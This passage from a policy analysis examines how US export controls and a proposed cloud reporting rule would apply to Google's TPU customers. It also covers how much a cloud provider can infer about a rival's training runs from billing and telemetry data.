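It takes 326 Ironwood chips to exceed the threshold, compared with about 760 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU from 2022. Google offers Ironwood in pods, or linked groups, of 256 and 9,216 chips. One small pod comes to about 9.4 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Two small pods exceed it, and one large pod has about 28 times the threshold amount.

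This is a much lower bar than the one in Order 14110. At the 40 percent utilization assumed for the Paris laboratory, 325 Ironwoods perform about 6 × 10^17 operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^17) = about 1.7 × 10^8 seconds, or 5.3 years

Few developers would spend five years on one training run. In one year, the same chips could do about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The order's second condition, on cluster size, required about 21,700 Ironwoods, or 67 times as many chips.

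The new threshold is much easier to apply than the 10^26 figure. TPP measures capacity, so a provider can calculate it from the number and type of chips it has assigned to a customer. The 10^26 figure is a total that builds up over months, and before the run starts a provider can only estimate it from the customer's plans.

It is also cruder, because TPP does not account for how long chips are rented, so 400 chips rented for a weekend appear to count the same as 400 rented for a year. The bureau is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them, so hosting a Chinese company's finished chatbot may require a license, even if the chatbot is for users in Europe.

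The threshold applies to linked data centers together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unit. A provider therefore cannot avoid it by spreading a customer across neighboring buildings. This could be the most important definition in the rule for Google, which runs large networks of data centers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing that serves companies from Macau and the D:5 countries separate from the rest.

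The link has to be between the data centers, though, so a customer can stay under the limit by dividing its demand among unconnected providers. A developer that rents 300 Ironwoods from each of four such providers has 1,200 chips, and none of the providers exceeds the limit. Chips spread over four providers are much less useful for one large training run, because they have to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for running a finished model.

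It is also unclear how the limit applies when several covered customers share a data center. The bureau's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 Ironwoods in Finland, neither exceeds the limit alone, but together they do. The firm's lawyers specifically suggest that companies comment on the aggregation method.

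### What the provider has to find out

The 2024 proposal listed what to collect from each foreign customer, down to the internet addresses it connected from. In the remote access rule, the bureau says data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in Macau or the D:5 countries owns any part of them or controls them, even through other companies. The emphasis is on reaching the right conclusion about the customer, and complete records will not necessarily protect a provider that makes a mistake.

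If the Paris laboratory is independent and French, Google can rent it 22,000 Ironwoods in Finland without a license under this rule and without reporting the training run. If a company in Shenzhen then buys the laboratory, Google needs a license to continue, because the laboratory's ultimate parent now has its headquarters in China. The laboratory's name, address and bank account may all stay the same. A check when the account opens would miss the change, so a provider has to keep checking, much as a bank does.

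Minority stakes are harder to judge. A Chinese investor with 30 percent of the laboratory would not ordinarily count as its parent, but the provider still has to look into such a stake. If a founder has moved the head office from Shenzhen to Singapore while most of the staff stayed behind, the provider also has to decide whether the new headquarters is real.

The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so it also applies to a customer's own customers. If the Paris laboratory lets a company in Hangzhou use some of its chips, or trains a model on that company's behalf, Google could need a license once it knows. A provider that wants to be safe will ask who the work is for and write the answer into the contract. Many of these questions resemble those in the 2024 proposal, but the answers may stay inside the company unless it applies for a license or the government investigates.

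### Does Commerce have the authority?

The Commerce Department's power over exports may not extend to a rental in which no chip moves. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let Commerce control remote access to restricted items, including access through a cloud service, as it controls exports. Commerce would still have to write rules before any customer was restricted. Those rules could cover remote use of chips in a data center in Iowa, because they would apply to access rather than shipment.

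The bill went to the Senate, and in November Commerce went ahead with the rule without it. The rule therefore regulates rentals indirectly, by regulating the movement or change of use of the underlying chips.

The case for Commerce is strongest for new shipments. Export controls have long taken account of what a buyer will do with an item, so a license that depends on who will use the chips is fairly ordinary. The bureau calls such a license "a logical extension of existing controls".

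The case is weaker for chips that reached a foreign data center before November. To require a license there, Commerce has to treat renting time on a chip as a transfer of the chip, or at least as a change in its use. An operator could reply that the bureau said for years that export controls did not cover cloud computing, and that the House would have had little reason to vote for a power Commerce already had. The argument from the House vote is weaker than it seems, since legislators often pass bills to settle a doubt. The bureau's past advice is a more serious objection, because companies relied on it when they signed contracts and built data centers. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements as "significant but contestable".

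A court may not decide the matter soon. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the ordinary grounds for challenging a regulation, and a company that depends on the bureau for licenses has reason to avoid suing it. The House committee on competition with China, the Select Committee on the CCP, also shows little sign of resistance. In its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step".

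### From a report to a license

The 2024 proposal would usually have let a provider keep serving a customer it had reported, but under the remote access rule, whether a provider may supply the chips depends on what it knows about the customer. If Google concludes that a laboratory's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, it must get a license, keep the rental under about 325 Ironwood chips, or turn the customer away.

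This gives a provider a stronger reason to investigate than a reporting duty would, because a mistake can make the sale itself illegal. It also makes caution more harmful to the customer, because an unnecessary refusal deprives a developer of computing power, which is worse than the loss of some privacy from an unnecessary report. A provider that is unsure about a complicated ownership structure may find it easier to refuse.

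The customer also depends on the provider to apply for a license. The exporter, or the owner or operator of the data center, must get the license, and a provider that would rather not apply can decline the business. An independent data center company that declines loses revenue. Google would too, but it would also gain from the delay if the customer was training a competitor to Gemini.

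## Google's chip customers and who answers for them

How often Google would have to report on a rival, or apply for a license to serve one, depends on who uses its chips. Most of the known large users are American, and neither the 2024 proposal nor the remote access rule imposes many requirements on serving them. Both also depend on knowing which company is the provider. That was easy while Google rented out every TPU itself, but since 2026 a TPU can also reach its user through a lease, a sale or another company's cloud.

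### Anthropic's contracts

Google Cloud announced an agreement in October 2025 that lets Anthropic use up to one million TPUs. If all were Ironwoods working on a single job at 40 percent utilization, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 15 hours. Anthropic would not use them that way, but 25,000 Ironwoods in one data center would be enough to meet the cluster condition in Order 14110.

Anthropic made a second agreement in April 2026, with both Google and Broadcom, the chip company that works with Google on TPU design. Tom's Hardware puts the October 2025 deal at 1 gigawatt of data center capacity, which is usually measured by the electricity it draws, coming online during 2026. The new agreement adds about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027. Broadcom told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Anthropic would get this capacity "through Broadcom", according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs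 Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Anthropic (2026) says the vast majority of it will be in the United States, where the remote access rule probably does not apply.

The prices became public when Anthropic prepared to sell shares on the stock market. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus American law requires, on 26 October, amended it twice in early November, and then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

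In the October version of the agreement, Anthropic committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033. The amendment of 2 November raised the minimum to $121.3 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). This averages about $16.5 billion a year. If Anthropic uses less, it must pay the difference.

The lease amounts are less certain. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes $161.2 billion on equipment leases from Broadcom. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $125.2 billion for a five-year lease, excluding interest. Interest may explain much of the gap, or the larger figure may include other leases.

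Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion but leaves this estimate out of its table of firm commitments, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Google is only one of the suppliers, so other companies will also provide Anthropic with Google's chips.

These terms make it expensive for Anthropic to leave. A provider normally has a reason to behave because a customer that distrusts it can take its business elsewhere. But Anthropic can end the Google agreement early only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic also runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD and manages them all as one pool, so it could move a sensitive training run away from Google, but it would still owe Google the minimum.

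### What Google owns and what it can withhold

Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, adding to investments that began in 2023. The agreement also lets Anthropic request up to $20 billion more until December 2030. To get the money, Anthropic has to meet revenue targets and certain conditions in its computing contracts with other companies. Google can defer the part of the funding that depends on revenue. Zinner notes that Anthropic has beaten such revenue targets before and had drawn none of the money by the end of June.

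Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offering price. Any purchase would reduce the remaining financing by the same amount. Google had not used the option as of the November 2 filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

The agreement caps Google's ownership of Anthropic at 14.99 percent, though Google can waive the cap. Google's shares carry no vote except where the law requires one, so it cannot use them to choose Anthropic's directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Google's influence comes from its contracts, under which it supplies chips that Anthropic needs and decides whether to release some of the money that would pay for them.

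Outsiders would have trouble measuring this influence. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 SEC filings. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not name Anthropic in its filings and referred to "a private company". Anthropic named Google, but its lists of main shareholders and related parties are based on voting shares, so they omit Google's stake. Rijo found that Anthropic had also blacked out the price of each group of chips and the revenue targets that unlock Google's money in the published contracts.

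The 2024 proposal would not have filled these gaps. In a training report, the provider would have had to name the customer's ultimate beneficial owner but not state its own stake in the customer. If Anthropic had been foreign, Google could have filed a complete report on it without mentioning that Google was its shareholder, lender and competitor.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors about suppliers that compete with it. It described its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "multifaceted and complex", and said that these companies might "prioritize their own compute needs" or "gain insight" into its business and computing needs that "could inform their competitive strategies". Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that Google has done either.

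Google has been fairly open about the first risk, though. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told investors in July 2026 that the company's first priority was "allocating what we need to compete at the frontier" (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). This isn't improper, since Google designs the chips and can decide how many to keep. But when TPUs are scarce, the company that would report on Gemini's competitors also decides how many chips they get.

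An unnecessary delay to one of Anthropic's training runs could also cost Google money by reducing the value of its Anthropic shares, the $121.3 billion it is owed and the fees it earns when its cloud customers buy Claude. But Gemini matters far more to Google than one contract. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the minimum payments come to about 4 percent of Alphabet's yearly revenue. It is hard to say which interest would matter more in practice, and that might depend on which part of Google made the decision.

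### Apple, from renting chips to buying models

Apple trained its language models on TPUs it rented through Google's cloud. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) reports that Apple used 8,192 fourth-generation TPUs to train the larger model, which runs on servers, and 2,048 TPUs of a later type to train a smaller one for phones and laptops.

Training on this scale would have looked very different under the two sets of rules. A fourth-generation TPU has a peak speed of about 275 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second:

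8,192 × 2.75 × 10^14 = about 2.3 × 10^18 operations per second

8,192 × 275 × 16 = about 36 million TPP

The first figure is about 2 percent of the cluster speed set in Order 14110. At 40 percent utilization, Apple would have needed three and a half years to reach 10^26 operations. The second figure is three times the threshold in the remote access rule. If a foreign company had done what Apple did, Google would not have had to report it under the provisional test. But a Chinese company that rented the same cluster in Finland today would need a license.

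In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. Rijo's table of the largest technology companies lists Apple as using Gemini for Siri, its voice assistant, and shows no supply of chips or computing power between Apple and Anthropic. Apple, a past customer for Google's chips, is therefore now a customer for its models too, and has less reason than Anthropic to fear Google as a rival in building models.

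Buying access to a finished model is not IaaS, but a supplier may also train a custom version for a client. Suppose a phone maker in Seoul, rather than Apple, paid Google to train a very large model. Under the 2024 proposal, Google would have had to report the training even though its own staff did it. This is one of the few ways the proposal could have led to a report about a model closely related to Gemini.

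### Other users at home and abroad

Other American developers have shown interest in TPUs. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had begun renting them from Google. OpenAI replied that it was testing some of the chips and had no plans to use them at scale. In November 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta was in talks to rent TPUs in 2026 and install them in its own data centers in 2027. Both companies compete with Google's Gemini models, and Google would not have had to report either one because both are American.

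Foreign developers that train on TPUs are less prominent, but they are the customers the proposal was written for. One example is Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. Its researchers described a system for training on fourth-generation TPUs in *Scalable Training of Language Models using JAX pjit and TPUv4* (2022). Cohere competes with Google for business customers, so it closely fits the worrying case of a foreign rival that rents Google's chips to build a competing product.

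But whether Google would ever have reported Cohere depends on the threshold. In 2022 very few developers trained at GPT-4's scale, and the provisional threshold of 10^26 operations is roughly five times Epoch AI's estimate for that model. Among the TPU customers known by name, only Anthropic has contracts clearly large enough for runs that large. If Commerce had adopted the proposal with this threshold, Google might have filed very few reports on TPU customers in the first years, and perhaps none on a serious competitor.

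That could change fairly quickly. A developer in Paris or Abu Dhabi with enough money can now rent the 22,000 Ironwoods that would meet both conditions, and each new generation of chips lowers that number. Commerce could also have set a lower threshold. The conflict of interest would then matter most for a handful of well-funded foreign laboratories, which need so much computing power that they have fewer places to rent it than small customers do.

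### Four ways a TPU reaches its user

In the simplest arrangement, the customer rents TPUs in Google's cloud. Google owns or controls the chips, signs the contract and sends the bill, so it knows who the customer is, though not necessarily who the customer is working for. Google is clearly the provider under the 2024 proposal. If a rental abroad needs a license under the remote access rule, Google has to apply for it, as exporter or as operator of the data center. Anthropic's October 2025 deal and Apple's training runs are examples of this arrangement.

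A lease divides the provider's role among several companies. Broadcom agreed to accept notes, a form of debt, in place of up to $42 billion of the rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes it. According to Rijo, these notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. Separate financing uses special-purpose vehicles, companies set up to own particular assets and borrow against them. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a vehicle that borrows about $36 billion, buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Forkast puts the total debt in such vehicles at $71 billion and names the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone as the arrangers.

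Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's name for its plan to rely less on the large clouds. Forlini explains that outside partners will find the land and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing power. So Google designs the chip, Broadcom supplies it, a financing vehicle may own it, another company manages the data center, and Anthropic decides what to run on it.

All of these companies are likely to know that Anthropic is the user, because the rent depends on its credit. It is much less clear which of them would count as the provider. A vehicle that only owns chips and collects rent does not seem to offer IaaS as the 2024 proposal defined it. A company that keeps the machines running for the customer might, and so might Broadcom if it delivers working capacity rather than just equipment. If the lessee were foreign, each could plausibly argue that another company should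 file the report.

The remote access rule works somewhat better for a lease, because it applies to whoever exports the chips or changes their use. For a foreign data center, at least one of these companies would need a license if the chips served a covered company on a large enough scale. The companies would still have to agree on who applies, and a financing vehicle with no staff of its own would have trouble investigating who owns a customer.

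Unlike Google, Broadcom does not sell a rival to Claude, so as a reporting agent it would have little to gain from a delay. But KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that the debt could be converted into Anthropic shares and that Anthropic stands to become the largest customer of Broadcom's chip design business in 2027. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financier creates "potential conflicts of interest". A company in this position might be too lenient with its customer, as the banks were before regulators began to fine them.

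Google has also begun to sell TPUs outright. It first delivered them to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026 but did not name the buyers, according to Ghoshal. By the third quarter, these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Thomas Kurian, the cloud division's chief executive, said customers buy a whole system, including software, storage and networking.

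A buyer that trains its own models on its own chips has no IaaS provider, just as Google has none when it trains Gemini. The 2024 proposal was aimed at rentals, so a foreign developer could probably have avoided the training report by buying the hardware. Sales by Google may have been an exception. The proposal required cloud providers to report any "transaction" that could result in training a covered model, and it defined a transaction broadly as a transfer of value. Google is a cloud provider because of its other business, so on a literal reading it might have had to report a sale of TPUs to a foreign laboratory. Broadcom could have sold the same chips to the same laboratory without reporting the sale, if it did not also offer IaaS. Commerce probably did not intend this.

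Export controls apply to sales more directly. If Google ships a TPU system to a buyer's data center in Finland, it has to consider whom that data center will serve. After the sale, Google may have no way to find out. If the buyer later rents part of the system to the company in Hangzhou, the buyer, not Google, has to apply for a license, and Google might learn about the rental only if it still supports the system's software.

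The fourth arrangement is resale by another cloud company, which rents TPU capacity to its own customers. Google may not know who the end users are. If the other company is American, it is itself a provider under the 2024 proposal and would report its own foreign customers. A foreign company that rents TPUs from Google and rents them out again is a foreign reseller, so it would have had to pass its customers' details to Google for onward reporting, giving Google information about developers that had chosen to deal with another company. A foreign company that bought the chips and runs its own cloud does not resell a Google service, so it would seem to fall outside the proposal.

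The remote access rule covers foreign resellers whether they rent chips from Google or own them. If Google rents chips abroad to a reseller that serves a Chinese company, that company's "indirect access" counts toward the threshold. A reseller that owns the chips needs the license itself if it begins to serve such a company on that scale.

The less Google is involved in running the chips, the fewer chances it has to treat a rival unfairly when reporting customers to the government. But under the 2024 proposal, often no report would have been made at all, because the duty did not clearly pass to anyone else. A foreign laboratory worried about Google could have avoided its attention by buying chips, but so could a laboratory that wanted to hide a dangerous project from the government.

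### The customers under both regimes

The table applies the two sets of rules to real and hypothetical users. It assumes that the 2024 proposal had taken effect as drafted, with the provisional test from Order 14110, and that no customer acts on behalf of someone else. The last column covers only licenses for remote use, because shipping the chips can require a license for other reasons.

| User of TPUs | Headquarters | How it gets them | Training report under the 2024 proposal? | License under the remote access rule? |
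|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Google's cloud; lease through Broadcom | No | No |
| Apple | United States | Google's cloud | No | No |
| OpenAI | United States | Google's cloud, in tests reported in 2025 | No | No |
| Cohere | Canada | Google's cloud, as of 2022 | Yes, for a large enough run | No |
| Laboratory in Paris (hypothetical) | France | 22,000 Ironwoods in Google's cloud | Yes | No, unless its ultimate parent is in a covered country |
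| The same laboratory | France | Its own data center, with chips it bought | Probably not | No, unless its ultimate parent is in a covered country |
| AI company in Hangzhou (hypothetical) | China | 5,000 Ironwoods in Google's cloud in Finland | No, because the cluster is too small | Yes |
| The same company | China | 5,000 Ironwoods in Google's cloud in Iowa | No, because the cluster is too small | Probably not |
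| Google, for Gemini | United States | Its own chips | No | No |

Under the identification half of the proposal, Google might have had to treat Anthropic's co-founders as beneficial owners because they control most of the votes. If a co-founder who was neither a U.S. citizen nor a permanent resident moved abroad, the account could have come under the customer identification program. Google would then have collected more records about Anthropic, but it still would not have reported Anthropic's training runs, because Anthropic would have remained an American company.

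Anthropic is the customer with the most at stake in Google's neutrality, but the 2024 proposal would not have required Google to report it. The conflict would affect Anthropic only if Congress extended the reports to American customers. A new executive order alone would probably not be enough, because the emergency powers behind the proposal concern dealings with foreigners.

There is a reasonable case for such an extension. A model's risks do not depend on where its developer is incorporated, and Order 14110 had required American developers to report on themselves, so a provider's report would have offered a way to check theirs. But the 2024 form, with its 15-day deadline and its estimates of each run's size and dates, would fit Anthropic's contracts poorly. Anthropic and Google signed their current agreement, which runs until 2033, in March 2026 and amended it as late as October. Google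 would have had to ask Anthropic about models it might train several years later, or file a report showing little more than that Anthropic had rented many chips.

Anthropic's answers would also have covered only part of its computing. Google would have reported the chips in its own cloud, but the duty to report the 3.5 gigawatts arriving through Broadcom from 2027 might have fallen to Broadcom, a data center operator, or no one. An extension to American customers would therefore also need a new definition of the provider, and Congress would have to decide whether Google should answer for chips it designed but does not run.

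## What a provider can see of a customer's training run

When a customer rents TPUs in Google's cloud, Google can learn when a training run started, how large it is and roughly when it will end without reading the customer's code or data. A report to the government could rest largely on these facts, and a competitor could use them too.

### The traces that training leaves

A cloud provider has the customer's name, payment details and login records. Its billing system also records the type and number of chips and the hours of use, records that Heim and colleagues consider very difficult for a customer to alter. Other instruments measure power consumption, the traffic between machines, and how busy each chip and its memory are. The researchers interviewed six cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often already collect such measurements to improve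 their services.

A provider can use these measurements to tell training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. In training, thousands of connected chips work in step on one job. They stay about equally busy for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. In inference, the chips answer requests as they arrive, so the load rises and falls with demand.

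Training and inference also differ in electricity use. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of research on power supply, describes training as thousands of chips running at or near their rated power for days or months. A study summarized in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that training leaves only about 3 percent of the planned power supply unused, because all the servers peak together, while inference leaves about 21 percent unused.

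At a finer scale, each round of training has a phase of heavy computation and a phase in which the chips exchange results and draw less power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that this cycle repeats about once a second. In their simulations, a meter on a data center's power supply detected at least 96 percent of ordinary training runs, while mistaking inference for training 1 percent of the time. They did not test the method on a real data center, and other equipment with a similar cycle would also set it off. They cite an earlier experiment in which a sensor on a GPU's power cables reached 97 percent accuracy.

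*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects training from nine routine readings from Nvidia chips, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, taken once a second. The software needed only a few seconds of readings and distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy across 1,404 runs. It wrongly labeled about 3 percent of the other work as training. No run used more than eight chips, so these figures may not carry over to a cluster of 20,000 TPUs.

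Heim and colleagues had similar doubts about earlier studies, some of which reached 95 percent accuracy. Researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake can produce a false report to a regulator. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that large customers declare what they are running. The provider would check the declaration against its measurements and investigate any mismatch. Google has nearly 100 TPU customers, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), so this seems manageable. But a Google employee would sometimes have to ask a competitor what it is training and decide whether to believe the answer.

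### Counting operations

A provider can estimate the size of a run in two ways. It can use chip-hours and an assumed utilization rate, which requires only billing data. This gives the customer's total computation, which may have gone into one large model or ten small ones. The provider can also measure how busy the chips were, which is more accurate.

Estimates of how many chips a training run needs depend heavily on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. But if each H100 has a top speed of about 990 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second, 38,000 chips would be enough over the same period at the same utilization.

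The provider normally cannot see the customer's code, training data or settings, so it does not know how the customer designed the model or how the model performed in safety tests. Heim and colleagues thought that confidential computing, which uses special hardware to prove such facts without revealing anything else, still needed development.

The 2024 proposal defines a covered model partly by whether it could help with cyberattacks. This is a problem because, although Google could count the operations in a training run fairly accurately, it would have to ask the customer what the model can do.

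### What Google records about TPUs

Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs*, a guide for customers, lists the measurements that Google's systems collect automatically. They include:

- the number of chips the customer has purchased, the number in use, and the block of machines they belong to;
- memory use, and the share of each chip's matrix-multiplying capacity in use;
- how long the current job has been running, and the name and version of the AI software framework;
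- the type and size of the data exchanges between groups of chips, and the delays in them.

According to Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library*, the system samples the utilization of the matrix units every second. Google defines utilization as the operations performed divided by the operations the chip could have performed. This is almost all a provider needs to estimate the size of a run, but it also has to know whether the customer is using eight-bit or sixteen-bit numbers.

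The data exchanges between chips could also reveal the model's approximate size. In one common arrangement, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model, and after every round the groups exchange a correction for each parameter. An engineer who knew that a customer used this arrangement could estimate the number of parameters from the amount of data exchanged.

A small program on the customer's rented machines collects many of these measurements. It comes with Google's standard TPU software and starts automatically. Chatterjee and Nasiri explain in *Stop Training Blind* that the program sends the data to Monarch, Google's global monitoring database, and that a customer can stop it with one command. Google would still know how many chips the customer had rented and for how long, because it needs this information for billing. For GPU machines, the *GCE GPU monitoring guide* also describes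 "out-of-band" measurements, which Google collects from the infrastructure.

Customers have good reason to leave the program on, since one faulty chip can hold up thousands of others. Google stores the data, but that does not mean the Gemini team can see it. Google's customer guides cover how customers can view their own data, but not which Google employees can view it.

Google's engineers may learn more when a customer asks for help. Chatterjee and Nasiri suggest an alert if use of the matrix units falls below 70 percent during training. The cause might be slow data loading, slow transfers to and from the chips, or time spent saving copies of the model. To fix this, an engineer may need to know how the customer has divided the model among the chips, and perhaps to see some of the code. Google could then learn about a competitor's design choices, which power and billing data would not reveal.

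### What the contracts allow

Google's standard terms give the most protection to what a customer puts into the cloud, which would include the data a laboratory uploads for training. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Google may use this "Customer Data" only to deliver the service, unless the customer agrees in writing to other uses.

Google has more freedom with "Service Data", which Google Cloud's privacy notice defines as personal information that Google collects or generates while providing and administering the service. A version of the notice quoted by ConductAtlas allows Google to search this data for patterns, combine it with information from its other products, and use it for "internal reporting and analysis". According to ConductAtlas's summary, Google keeps most Service Data for up to 180 days, and customers agree to this by using the service.

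The login times of a laboratory's engineers would be Service Data. But a measurement showing that 22,000 chips are running at 40 percent of capacity is neither personal information nor something the customer uploaded, so neither definition clearly covers it. Heim and colleagues recommended that providers state in their terms of service how they collect, store and use such measurements.

A customer might therefore have to rely on the general duty of confidentiality. In terms for US government customers, Google Cloud (2019) promised to use what a customer tells it in confidence only to carry out the contract. If usage figures count as a laboratory's confidential information, a similar clause in its contract would probably stop Google from giving them to the people who plan Gemini releases. The 2019 terms also let Google use customers' feedback "without restriction", and a later version kept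 that clause. If a rival's engineer suggests a way to make TPUs faster, such a clause lets Google use the idea to train Gemini.

These are standard terms. A customer as large as Anthropic negotiates its own contract and may have obtained stricter ones.

### What a competitor would want to know

Several of the facts in Google's systems would be useful to a competitor:

- **Start date:** when the customer finished its experiments and committed to a design.
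- **Cluster size:** how much the customer is spending, and how ambitious the model is.
- **Duration:** the total number of operations and, if the customer has booked the chips for a fixed period, the likely end of the run.
- **Restarts:** whether the run is in trouble and may be late.
- **The shift from training to serving:** that a release is probably near, and how much demand the customer expects.

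The following record is invented. It continues the example of the laboratory in Paris that rents 22,000 Ironwoods.

| Dates | Chips in use | Average use of matrix units | Other activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–31 March | 200 to 2,000 | 10 to 50 percent, uneven | Dozens of jobs lasting hours or days |
| 1–20 April | 22,000 | 40 percent, steady | One job, with little internet traffic |
| 21–24 April | 22,000 reserved, mostly idle | Near zero | Four restarts, each failing within an hour |
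| 25 April–3 June | 22,000 | 40 percent, steady | One job, with little internet traffic |
| 4–30 June | 6,000 | 15 to 45 percent, uneven | Many shorter jobs |
| 1–14 July | 1,500 | High on weekdays, low at night | Regular traffic with the laboratory's offices |
| 15 July | No change | No change | Laboratory reserves 12,000 more chips in three regions from 10 August |

An analyst at Google could work out most of the story from this. The laboratory experimented in March and began its main run on 1 April. It lost four days to a fault and finished on 3 June, after 60 days of training:

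22,000 × 4.6 × 10^15 × 0.40 = about 4.05 × 10^19 operations per second

4.05 × 10^19 × 5.18 million seconds = about 2.1 × 10^26 operations

If the laboratory used sixteen-bit numbers, the total would be about half that, still just over 10^26. The jobs in June look like further training to refine the finished model, and the traffic in July looks like staff trying it out. The new reservation suggests a public release around 10 August in three parts of the world.

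Google would then have almost four weeks' notice of the probable date, and it would have known since early June that a large model was coming. It could release a new Gemini model the week before, or offer discounts to companies that might otherwise wait for the laboratory's model.

The analyst could also be wrong, since the model might have turned out badly or the new chips might be for an existing product. The record also leaves out any work the laboratory does on another company's chips. But a provider that has served a customer for years can compare the record with earlier ones. If the laboratory released each of its last two models about ten weeks after the main run ended, mid-August is a fairly safe guess for the third.

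### What the FTC found

The FTC's study offers some evidence of what cloud companies learn in practice. In January 2024 the agency ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide contracts, internal documents and written answers about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The companies supplied information until September 2024. Because the FTC's staff pooled much of what they learned, most of the findings can't be attributed to Google or to either of the other two cloud companies specifically.

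At least one cloud company could see how many customers its partner had and how the partner's revenue changed from week to week. At least one partnership contract required the developer to share financial and performance information. One cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. At least one partnership let one company's employees work inside the other, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on knowledge about technology.

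Some of the cloud companies saw this knowledge as a reason to partner. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". One of the five companies identified a risk that cloud companies would start "cloning" their partners' research.

Much of this information came from special agreements, and an ordinary TPU customer would not have to share its revenue or host Google's engineers. The staff also warned against applying the findings to all relationships between cloud companies and developers. But the "crystal ball" is relevant to any large customer, because ordering chips years in advance reveals its plans to the supplier.

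The companies said little in public about the FTC's study. When it began, a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that Google hoped the study would "shine a bright light" on companies less open than Google Cloud. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon declined to comment. When the FTC published its report a year later, Google, Amazon and Anthropic declined to comment and OpenAI did not immediately respond, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Rima Alaily, said that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had helped create "one of the most successful AI startups in the world" and had encouraged investment. In the remarks BNN Bloomberg quoted, she did not address access to sensitive information.

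### What a reporting duty would add

Google would know the size and timing of the Paris laboratory's training run even if no law required a report. But Google can measure a run only as it happens, while the report due on 16 March would have given Google the laboratory's own plan nearly five months before the likely release.

A competitor could also use some of the answers about training practices and security that the report requires. For example, if someone had stolen a model from the laboratory, Google's sales staff might mention the theft to a bank that was choosing between the laboratory's model and Gemini. A laboratory that feared this might give Google vague or incomplete answers, and the government would receive a worse report than if the laboratory had filed it directly.

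A report would also bring together information normally spread across the company. Billing staff, support engineers and lawyers may each know part of what a customer is doing, but whoever certifies the report as complete has to see most of it.

Google learns less of this kind of information through the remote access rule, because the rule gives it no reason to ask how a customer protects its weights.

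Heim and colleagues expected oversight through cloud providers to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would involve few providers and few customers. That is reasonable for the cloud market as a whole, but the few customers that train models on this scale are also the ones most likely to compete with Gemini.

The 2024 proposal would have changed little for Anthropic, but Google can already measure Anthropic's use of TPUs in Google's own cloud. Google probably sees less of Anthropic's use of the TPUs it leases through Broadcom, because another company manages the data centers and Google does not bill Anthropic by the chip-hour.

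## What neutrality demands of a reporting agent

A cloud provider that can follow a competitor's training run this closely has what it needs to write a very good report on it. It may also have reasons to write a poor one, to write none, or to show the draft to its own AI laboratory. A provider that avoids one of these failures may still commit another, so it helps to split neutrality into five conditions:

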